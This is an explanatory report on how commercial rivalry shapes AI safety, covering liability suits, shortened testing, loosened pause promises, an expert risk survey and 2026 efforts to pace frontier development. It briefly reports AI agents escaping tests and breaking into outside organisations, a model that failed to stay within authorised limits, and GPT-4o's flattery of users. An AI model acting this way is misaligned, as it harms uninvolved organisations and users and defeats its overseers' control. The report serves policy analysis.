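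A more important dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product. Makers of defective products can be liable even if they were careful, but someone suing over a service generally has to prove carelessness. OpenAI says it provides a service. In the Florida State cases, it also argued that a chatbot isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

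The free-speech group FIRE warns that if the plaintiffs won broadly, AI companies would refuse to help with anything that could go wrong, from a toothache to a leaking roof. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* describes two people who needed liver transplants after they trusted an encyclopedia and ate poisonous mushrooms in 1988. They sued the publisher and lost, because the court feared that liability would deter authors from writing about useful subjects. FIRE also cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, including one over Google's Gemini.

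The mushroom case is a good argument against punishing a chatbot's maker for an honest factual error. It is less relevant to a chatbot that spends months agreeing with one lonely person, because the encyclopedia's publisher printed the same page for every reader and did not adjust it to win anyone's approval. FIRE accepts that a chatbot can be a search engine, a companion or an agent, and that free-speech law may treat these differently.

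A large number of suicides among ChatGPT users would not be enough to establish that ChatGPT caused them. At the worldwide rate of about 9 per 100,000 a year, a group of 800 million people would have about 72,000 suicides annually whether or not they used a chatbot. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or 1.2 million out of 800 million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A chatbot that responds well could save some of them.

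In an individual case, the conversations are the best evidence. OpenAI says the Raines quoted selected excerpts, and it filed the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't yet judge who is right.

### Shorter tests and looser promises

The evidence that rivalry shortened testing comes mostly from unnamed employees. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the main safety tests of the original GPT-4o into about a week, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI released the model on 13 May, one day before Google's annual developer conference. The company acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams but said it hadn't cut corners.

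In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. Testers had found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. That could be true, and better tests may make up for a shorter testing period. But automated tests failed to detect GPT-4o's flattery later that month.

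Other companies have published their safety findings late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later. Elon Musk's xAI launched Grok 4 that July and published its safety report in August. The day before the launch, an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on X, which xAI attributed partly to instructions to match the tone of the posts it was answering. Customers had to decide whether to trust the new models before they could read the safety reports, though a late report doesn't prove that a company skipped the tests.

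OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and which safeguards it requires before release. In April 2025 the company added a clause saying that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

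The clause resembles the excuse that somebody else would have done it anyway, except that it sets conditions. If a rival has already released a dangerous tool to the public, withholding a similar one prevents less harm. But OpenAI itself would judge whether the conditions had been met, and a rival with the same clause could use OpenAI's release to justify relaxing its own rules.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a promise from its original 2023 policy to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up with them. Under the new version, the company would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also pointed to the lack of government action. It promised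 instead to publish its safety goals and regular reports on risk.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete. In the two-firm example, a firm that tests alone loses money, and the other firm's product still harms the public. But each firm that stays in the race makes it a little harder for the others to stop, even those that want to. A promise to pause is most useful when a company has the most to lose by pausing. If the company withdraws that promise as competition intensifies, its rivals and the public learn not to rely on the next one.

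Both companies cited rivals as a reason for these changes, which is good evidence that rivalry affected what they were willing to promise. The changes don't show that either company tested any particular model less.

### What 272 experts thought of the race

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 kinds of AI risk, including competition. The survey used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. It had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them.

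For each risk they knew about, the experts estimated the likelihood of five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They made one set of estimates assuming that nobody took extra precautions and another assuming that companies and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

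Without extra precautions, the experts gave competition an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks, and a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe (95% interval 12.0% to 21.6%). With precautions, that chance fell to 7%, one of the largest drops for any risk. This may mean that the experts thought competition was easier to restrain than most dangers, though Saeri and colleagues caution that risks with high ratings also had more room to fall.

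These estimates are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. The experts weren't trained forecasters, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry more than their colleagues. Specialists in other fields have tended to give higher odds of extreme events than people with a record of accurate forecasting. The definition of catastrophe also covers very different events. Alphabet's shares lost about $100 billion in value on the day investors learned of Bard's mistake, which is far less serious than a million deaths.

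Competition is also hard to separate from the other 23 risks, since a company in a hurry does harm by releasing something that is dangerous for another reason. When the experts could each name three top concerns from the whole list, competition wasn't among the five chosen most often. The survey shows that many specialists take competition seriously as a risk, but it can't be used to determine whether any company has cut its tests short.

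The experts' other answers fit the idea of an externality. They considered users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI's risks, and the companies that build general-purpose models only moderately vulnerable. They held governments and those companies mainly responsible for preventing harm.

### Accidents during testing

The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents began during tests, so longer testing before release would not have prevented them. It might have given the agents more chances to get out.

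The organisations that were broken into hadn't chosen to use the agents and, in most cases, had no reason to expect them. A check before public release therefore comes too late for a system that can act on the internet while its makers are still testing it. They need to check beforehand whether the test environment can contain the agent. The biologists at Asilomar had the same problem with recombinant DNA, and their answer was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

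The incidents also gave the companies information they could use before selling more capable agents. But the law is less clear about accidents in testing than about faulty products. Iowa's suit against OpenAI includes a separate claim over how the company tests autonomous agents, according to Bernard and Hendrix.

### Did holding models back cost anything?

Companies have sometimes decided to delay a release. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for nine months because it feared misuse. Three decisions in 2026 involved far more valuable models.

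In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software, to a limited group of organisations so that they could fix their systems before attackers had similar tools. In September OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its own framework. It released a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests and gave only a small group access to the model's full cyber abilities. Later that month The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

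On 16 September, after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slower pace, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that none of them had named a model that would arrive later as a result. The last decision, less than two weeks later, meant that OpenAI had such a model.

None of the three decisions seems to have hurt its company much. Anthropic could still charge selected customers for Mythos and sell its other models to everyone else, and Reuters put its annualised revenue above $65 billion by the end of July. OpenAI gave up only one part of what Astra could do. It gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, since nobody outside the company could buy that model, but it kept selling Astra. The day after news of the shelving broke, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation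 of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

Both companies might have grown faster if they had released everything, so these figures don't rule out a loss. But they suggest that holding back one model costs a company with several good products much less than it would cost the firm in the two-firm example, which had only one. A company may even gain from holding a model back, because calling it too powerful to release is good advertising and keeping a dangerous model off the market avoids lawsuits.

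The models that companies held back were dangerous in ways the companies had already decided to measure. OpenAI restricted Astra after the model crossed its written threshold for cyberattacks. But in April 2025 OpenAI had no threshold for flattery, so the people who thought GPT-4o felt off had only their own judgement to cite.

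## Is AI spreading faster than society can adjust, as social media did?

Critics of social media had seen something like GPT-4o's flattery before, in how Facebook ranked posts. In *Tristan Harris on How AI Worsens Ills Caused by Social Media*, a year before OpenAI's faulty update, Harris (2024) warned that AI would repeat the pattern. He called feed ranking society's first large-scale contact with AI, and chatbots and image generators its second. Social media companies wanted attention, while AI companies want to reach the market first, which he called "a dangerous incentive to race ahead." He argued that these incentives already make the outcome predictable.

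Harris blamed social media for "unprecedented mental-health crises in the young," which goes further than the experiments do. AI's social effects have also been hard to predict. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, notes that AI companions and chatbot-fuelled delusions surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people expected had not happened. It also notes that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of AI's abilities over the next five years proved very accurate, but his forecast of its social effects mostly did not. A company's incentives can suggest which problems it will be slow to notice, but not how much harm those problems will do.

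### Five shared attributes

Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a computer security specialist, made a more detailed comparison in an early 2024 essay posted on Schneier on Security. They named five attributes that made social media harmful and that they also saw in AI: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolisation.

Sanders and Schneier expected AI companies to come under pressure to put advertisements into conversations, where users would struggle to tell an honest recommendation from a paid one. In early 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for Americans using the free version or the cheapest subscription. It promised to label the advertisements, keep them separate from the chatbot's answers and not let them influence those answers. The pressure was real, but OpenAI has promised to avoid the form of advertising that worried Sanders and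 Schneier most.

Advertising leads to surveillance because advertisers pay more to reach people they know something about. Sanders and Schneier cite a Consumer Reports analysis that found more than 2,200 companies tracking each user's web activity on Facebook's behalf. AI could turn out worse than social media in this respect. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages themselves, so a chatbot's owner needs fewer outside sources.

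The comparison with social media is weaker for virality, because a Facebook post spreads when users pass it on, whereas a chatbot's answer normally goes to one person. AI can produce material that spreads on social networks, and Sanders and Schneier mention more than 1,100 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT, but those accounts still needed Twitter to reach people. Chatbots can affect many people at once because the same model answers all of them. A change to GPT-4o could alter millions of conversations within days without any user sharing anything.

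Lock-in also works differently for chatbots than for social media. Someone who leaves Facebook loses a way to keep up with friends, but a chatbot is just as useful to someone whose friends don't use it. Sanders and Schneier expected people to become attached to assistants that knew their habits, or that they treated as friends or therapists. Some people did, and when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored the model for paying customers within days.

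People might also feel trapped if they use AI mainly to keep up with others. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a study of an elite American college, found that 80% of students had adopted generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. A student who believes it raises everyone else's marks has a reason to use it, even if they would prefer that nobody did. But the study measured adoption, so it can't show how many students felt this way.

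Monopolisation hasn't happened yet. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete closely. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), also by Kapoor and Narayanan, says that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. Sanders and Schneier recommend stronger antitrust enforcement and rules that let people take their data to a competitor. Those measures would make it harder for a company to mistreat its customers. But if the main trouble with AI is the pressure to be first, as Harris thinks, more competitors could make it worse.

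### What is different about AI

Facebook depended on advertising, but AI companies earn much of their money from subscriptions and from businesses that pay by usage. A subscriber who chats all evening uses far more computing power than one who asks a single question, but pays the same. This weakens the motive to keep people talking but doesn't remove it, because most users don't subscribe. In February 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users and about 50 million subscribers. It still wants the rest to come back, and perhaps to subscribe or see an advertisement. GPT-4o's replies became flattering before ChatGPT carried any advertising.

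Firms and governments also buy AI, and unlike a teenager opening an app, they can insist on evidence that it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument at length in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They had examined about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods are harder to check, so organisations had been slow to trust them with such decisions.

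Institutions still make mistakes, and the people affected may have had no say. The medical records company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patients can't avoid such a tool the way social media users can delete an account. The tool did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it flagged in testing were ones doctors already suspected.

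The people who build AI have warned about it while selling it, whereas Sean Parker spoke out about Facebook years after leaving the company. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July asking the American government to help build tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and OpenAI's chief scientist. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the industry might have to pace itself to give society time "to harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

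Nobody gave lawmakers warnings like these about Facebook in 2004. The warnings also make it harder for the companies to claim later that they couldn't have foreseen the harm. But warnings are easy to give, and Harris complained that AI executives routinely welcomed regulation in public and then lobbied against it. Anthropic did at least go beyond general statements in June 2026, when it published a legislative proposal for compulsory testing of its own most capable models and said it would spend substantial sums supporting it.

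Rivalry between states gives governments a reason to hurry with AI that they never had with social media, because a country that falls behind in AI might lose a war. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), compares a country three years behind in powerful AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Narayanan and Kapoor argue, however, that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because a country that is careless about accidents mostly hurts itself. But they exclude military AI, where governments have the strongest reason to race.

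Some harms from AI might also be impossible to reverse. Facebook could stop rewarding angry reactions by changing a number, but it couldn't undo the deaths in Myanmar. A company that lets people download a model can't retrieve the copies. Amodei worries more about biological attacks than cyberattacks, because attackers would have a strong advantage over defenders and could do much more damage. An epidemic caused with the help of AI is still only a prediction, but if it is plausible, it is a better argument for testing before release than any of the evidence on social media and mood.

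Laws have come sooner for AI than they did for social media. In September 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared, California passed SB 53, which makes developers of the most capable models disclose their safety procedures. New York and Illinois passed similar laws, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect that August. Europe took 15 years to regulate the design of social media after its mass adoption.

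Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* doubts that binding rules will arrive in the one or two years that Amodei thinks remain before AI becomes extremely powerful, since even SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, took nearly three years. Three years is quick for a legislature, but whether it is quick enough depends on how fast AI is changing.

### Capability, availability and use

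An AI company can make a model more capable before anyone outside the company knows. It can then offer the model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, and most of them may go on working as before. People who disagree about how fast AI is arriving are often describing different stages of this process.

The research organisation METR measures a model's capability by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model can complete about half the time. According to Fudan University's summary of figures that Anthropic published in June 2026, models managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024 and later models managed tasks of about 12 hours, with the length doubling roughly every four months. If that continued, a law that took three years to pass would apply to models handling tasks 512 times as long as when it was drafted. Few employers would accept a 50% success rate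 from a worker, however. The tasks are also mostly software problems with answers that a computer can check, so progress in messier work may be slower.

Availability has also grown fast, though the most popular evidence is poor. Many people have pointed out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while Facebook and Instagram took years. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* objects that a social network is of little use until your friends join, while a chatbot works on the first day. A product can also attract curious people in two months, but that is too little time for them to change how they work. The guide adds that ChatGPT took about another year to reach 200 million users.

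That slowdown didn't last. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, less than three years after its release, while Facebook took almost eight years to reach 845 million monthly users. But only about a billion people were online in Facebook's early days, compared with about six billion in 2025, so ChatGPT had far more potential users. ChatGPT spread faster than Facebook, but the two-month comparison exaggerates the difference.

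Estimates of real use vary much more, because surveys count different things.

| Who or what | What counts as use | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms | AI in any business function | December 2025 to May 2026 | 17–20% |
| US firms, weighted by employees | AI in any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Individuals in the US | Generative AI for work | November 2025 | About 41% |
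| Hours worked in the US | Generative AI | August 2024 | 0.5–3.5% |

The first figure comes from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and the second from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on the same survey. They differ because large firms use AI more. If a town had nine shops with two employees each and a factory with 82, and only the factory used AI, then 10% of the town's firms would use AI, but 82% of its workers would have an employer that did. *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* shows the pattern in Census data up to August 2026, with about a fifth of the smallest firms using AI, compared with more than a third of the largest.

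The third figure, from Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, is higher partly because people can use a chatbot for work without their employer knowing or counting it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the last figure, an estimate, to show that many people can have used AI without using it much. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it involved only a small part of their working time. That estimate is old for this field, and people may well use AI for much more of their work now.

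Trends in AI use are harder to establish than current levels. Allen reports that the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) explains that in November the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI to produce goods or services and began asking whether they used it in any business function. More firms can say yes to the second question, so the two sets of answers can't be treated as a single trend. Between December and May, the share under the new wording stayed between 17% and 20%. If the length of tasks that models could handle doubled every four months, it would have more than doubled over the same period.

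Firms seem to predict their own AI use accurately. The Federal Reserve notes that about 9% of firms expected at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and that actual use matched this forecast by the end of June. In the 2026 survey, between 20% and 23% expected to be using it six months later. If they are right, AI use will grow steadily, but most firms will still not be using it.

By contrast, the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) calls AI's spread unprecedented, because the share of American employees using it at work doubled from 20% to 40% in two years, while the internet took around five years to reach similar levels. Anthropic sells AI and benefits if businesses think they are falling behind, but independent surveys give similar figures for individuals. The comparison with earlier technologies is weaker, because people can try a free chatbot in a minute on a computer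 they already own, whereas a family in the 1990s had to buy the computer first.

Firms that do adopt AI may deploy it faster than they can oversee it. IT Brew's *The industry wants AI to slow down* (2026) cites a report by ABBYY, a software vendor, in which six in ten US companies said they were adopting AI faster than they could govern it. In another report, by the consultancy Ernst & Young, 47% of US AI leaders said their organisation had bypassed its AI governance process for an urgent deployment. Both companies have something to sell to managers who worry about this. The 47% figure also doesn't distinguish organisations that bypassed the process once from those that do so every week. The surveys make it believable that some companies deploy AI before they are ready, but they are poor evidence of how many do so or whether it hurt anyone.

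### Treebeard and the electric motor

Amodei's essay of June 2026 begins by comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree while an army cuts down his forest. Amodei writes that in four years AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If progress continues for another year or two, he expects what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter."

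Amodei accepts that acting earlier had drawbacks. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought AI might one day help someone make biological weapons, but it didn't know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. This is the Collingridge dilemma, and Amodei says Anthropic ran into it with its own safety policy. He writes that a company with a fixed list of requirements can easily put 95% of its compliance effort into items that matter very little, while missing some of the biggest risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first. Amodei thinks that Claude Mythos Preview ended the uncertainty about cyberattacks, and that governments' first responses are at least a year behind.

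Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors still hadn't done much for productivity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they rearranged whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades too, because someone has to turn a model into a useful product, people have to learn what it does badly, and organisations and laws have to change. When asked what 2027 will look like, they said it would be much like 2025.

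The economy has so far behaved more as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. They quote the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about safety, as finding average growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. AI capabilities have developed more as Amodei expected. The two outcomes are compatible because Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that better models would take a long time to change how people work, not that models would stop improving.

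*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that current data are consistent with more than one future. The lack of a visible economic effect might mean that AI is spreading slowly, or it might be the start of a productivity J-curve, in which output stagnates or dips while firms reorganise and then climbs steeply. The review also cites a METR experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. This is a good reason to distrust people's own reports of how much AI helps them, but the programmers used tools from early 2025, and models have improved greatly since.

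The pace also differs between occupations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release, while experts expect self-driving vehicles still to be in limited use in 2030. A programmer can test a suggestion in seconds and discard it, but a self-driving car's mistake can kill someone, and the company that makes it has to satisfy regulators and the public.

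The main disagreement is whether much better AI would remove these obstacles itself. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claim that advanced AI will be slow to spread. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign the factory around it, a sufficiently capable AI system might learn a firm's habits on the job and reorganise its own work to suit them. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the obstacles lie outside the technology. A more capable system still can't give itself a licence, make patients trust it or finish a five-year drug trial in a week. Studying today's models can't settle the disagreement, because it is about systems that don't exist yet.

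Amodei shares some of their expectations. He notes that a new drug takes seven or eight years to get through regulation, and fears that agencies designed for a slower pace of change would delay treatments discovered with AI. On his account, the dangers of AI could reach society before many of its benefits do.

### Harms that need only one user

Slow adoption protects people from harms that grow with use. If half as many people talk to a flattering chatbot, it will mislead roughly half as many. Slow adoption gives far less protection when one person can use the technology to do enormous damage.

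Suppose one person in a million would use an AI model to attack a country's hospitals. If a company gives 10,000 people access, the chance that at least one of them would do so is about 1%. With a million people it is 63%, and with 100 million it is close to certain. Even if 90% of those 100 million never do anything serious with the model, which economists would describe as slow adoption, an attack is still almost certain, because the other 10 million would include about ten potential attackers. Ordinary firms' reluctance to change their habits therefore does almost nothing to reduce this risk, though Anthropic could reduce it by giving Mythos only to selected organisations.

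Kapoor and Narayanan agree that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, but they base their case on defence. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed unaided people for years. Anyone could download them, yet defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems. A would-be bioterrorist also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can watch for all of these. Restricting the best models, they argue, would delay attackers only for the few months until freely available ones catch up. They would rather work on making society harder to damage.

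Kapoor and Narayanan's plan requires schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to install new defences, but they expect these kinds of organisation to change slowly. The International AI Safety Report notes that small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack the expertise and equipment to use AI. An attacker can use a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may have to wait for next year's budget to pay for defences. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that such places are at risk and that the change won't be smooth. They also accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and even a few months could matter a great deal to a hospital that used them to prepare.

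AI can also do damage before it has any users, as happened when AI agents escaped from tests in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it, not when they develop it. They could reasonably reply that a system able to reach the internet is already deployed, whatever its makers call it. But in that case, tracking how quickly businesses adopt AI will not show when the danger begins.

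The same is true of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable systems that then do the same. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that the field was nowhere close to this in 2025, but concedes in a footnote that its authors are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves it. Amodei says AI now writes most of an AI company's code, but coding is only part of the work of inventing a better model. A company could still automate the rest without any shop or hospital changing what it does.

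## Can rival AI developers slow down together?

By the summer of 2026, people inside the leading AI companies were asking for a way to slow this process down. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had already published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk. No leading developer announced a pause, and that July Musk launched his own AI company, xAI.

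Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. He argues that the models of 2023 could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal. If he is right, a pause would have been least useful in 2023, when it was easiest to arrange.

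In June 2026, Anthropic called on the major laboratories to slow down or pause temporarily. Fudan University notes that the company had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares to the public days earlier. The AI company employees who signed July's statement to the American government acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They wanted an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI, which AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines as moderating when AI above a given capability level is developed.

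The signatories didn't commit their employers to anything. The table shows what companies did next.

| 2026 | Step | What it cost | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training | Weeks of work on new models | Mainly their own staff |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace, and three rivals agree | Some secrecy, for companies that let evaluators in | The evaluators |
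| Late September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | Research and engineering time | Mainly its own staff |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | Little so far, because it is voluntary | Outside auditors, if companies give them access |
| 22 November | OpenAI publishes a measure of its progress and proposes common limits | A commercial secret | Nobody without OpenAI's test data |
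| 30 November | Anthropic announces a training delay and a 14-day rule | At least six weeks on its next model | Evaluators, if they see the schedules and logs |

### Pauses without a deal

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training in August, after the incidents in which AI agents had broken out of their tests, and neither waited for a promise from the other. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of the month that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

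OpenAI's pause in September was broader. In the company's statement *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, say it came "at a real competitive cost." In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman adds that OpenAI suspended a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive. The claim of a competitive loss is plausible, because the engineers on those projects would otherwise have been improving products, but OpenAI hasn't said how large the loss was. The company also had selfish reasons to stop, since another break-in could have brought lawsuits and angry regulators, whatever its rivals were doing.

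### What the rivals agreed to in September

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners with employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders see what a company is doing but doesn't slow it down.

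Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis all replied the same day that they agreed. Altman also promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. None of the three named a model that their company would delay or a limit on how fast it would move.

A few days later, Altman said that pacing meant accepting slower progress than was possible, but not stopping, according to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. OpenAI had begun writing a safety case, an explicit argument that the work would be safe, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expected to make a model much more capable. This moves the check from release to training, where it might have caught the escaped agents. But OpenAI both writes the safety case and decides whether it is good enough.

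The White House accord followed on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The companies accepted it voluntarily, and none of those measures limits how fast they can train models.

Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei. Google said the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. The releases show that the September declarations left companies free to keep launching frontier models about as often as they liked. They didn't break any promise that Hassabis is known to have made, and Google may have trained the models before September.

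### Measuring a model before anyone knows what it can do

To keep to a common limit, companies need something they can all measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

Pachocki reported log-perplexity scores on OpenAI's own computer code. Log-perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and a lower score is better. The model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of *L* means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of *e*⁻ᴸ.

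| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further major abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The differences look small, but Pachocki argues that large new abilities have appeared as the score fell, and he doesn't know what the next ones will be. He wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will go below until researchers reach a specified milestone in monitoring AI, such as a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring (reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works). This is a sensible answer to the Collingridge dilemma, because companies could agree on a limit without first knowing which danger lay beyond it.

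However, perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning at length can make a model far more capable without improving its perplexity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build a much more dangerous model. Companies also train and test on different data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief does not consider the laboratories' scores directly comparable. It also reports that Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date.

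The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) notes that neither Pachocki's post nor TechCrunch's report on it mentions any other developer agreeing to the proposal. By publishing its scores, OpenAI gave its competitors a clearer view of its progress. Under the race models described earlier, this could help companies keep to a slow pace, or it could make a company that is slightly behind hurry to catch up. Publishing the scores is much safer if developers have agreed on a limit.

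### Six weeks, 14 days and 90 days

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which lists steps Anthropic had taken alone. The company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, so a later start normally means a later product. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay, and that it would last longer if the company wasn't satisfied by January.

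Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model to make later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers and to let a qualified agency lengthen it.

The rule is meant to interrupt recursive self-improvement. Suppose a company takes 90 days to build a model, and each model cuts the time needed for the next by a third. The second takes 60 days, the third 40, and the tenth just over two. Now suppose the company must wait before using each model to help build the next, and nobody can start on the next one without that help.

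| Wait before a model can help build the next | Days to finish five models | Days to finish ten models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 234 | 265 |
| 14 days | 290 | 391 |
| 60 days | 474 | 805 |
| 90 days | 594 | 1,075 |

Without a wait, the company builds the last five models in a month, too quickly for anyone to study one before the next is built. The wait adds little time at first, but it keeps the gaps between models from shrinking to nothing. The example exaggerates the delay, because a real company would keep working with its older model during the wait.

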